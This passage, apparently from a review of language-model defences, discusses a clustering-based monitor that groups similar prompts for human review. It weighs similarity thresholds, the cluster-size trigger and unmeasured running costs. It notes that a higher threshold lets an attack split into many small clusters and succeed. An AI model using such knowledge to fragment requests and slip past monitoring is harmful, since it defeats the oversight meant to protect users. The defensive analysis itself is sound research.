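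Lowering the similarity threshold merges more harmless prompts into large clusters, so each mistaken flag affects more people, but raising it splits an attack into many small clusters and lets more of it succeed. The cluster size that triggers a review has less effect on harmless users. When the researchers varied it from 2 to 20 members, false alarms hardly changed, and larger sizes required far fewer reviews.

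Fewer reviews should make the system cheaper to run, but Sabolić and colleagues didn't measure its delay, storage or total review costs. Brown and colleagues found almost no added delay for about 99% of requests, but that figure may not apply here because the two systems use different rules for when to call the second model. The Clio-style version would probably cost more, because a language model also summarises every request before the defence reaches a verdict.
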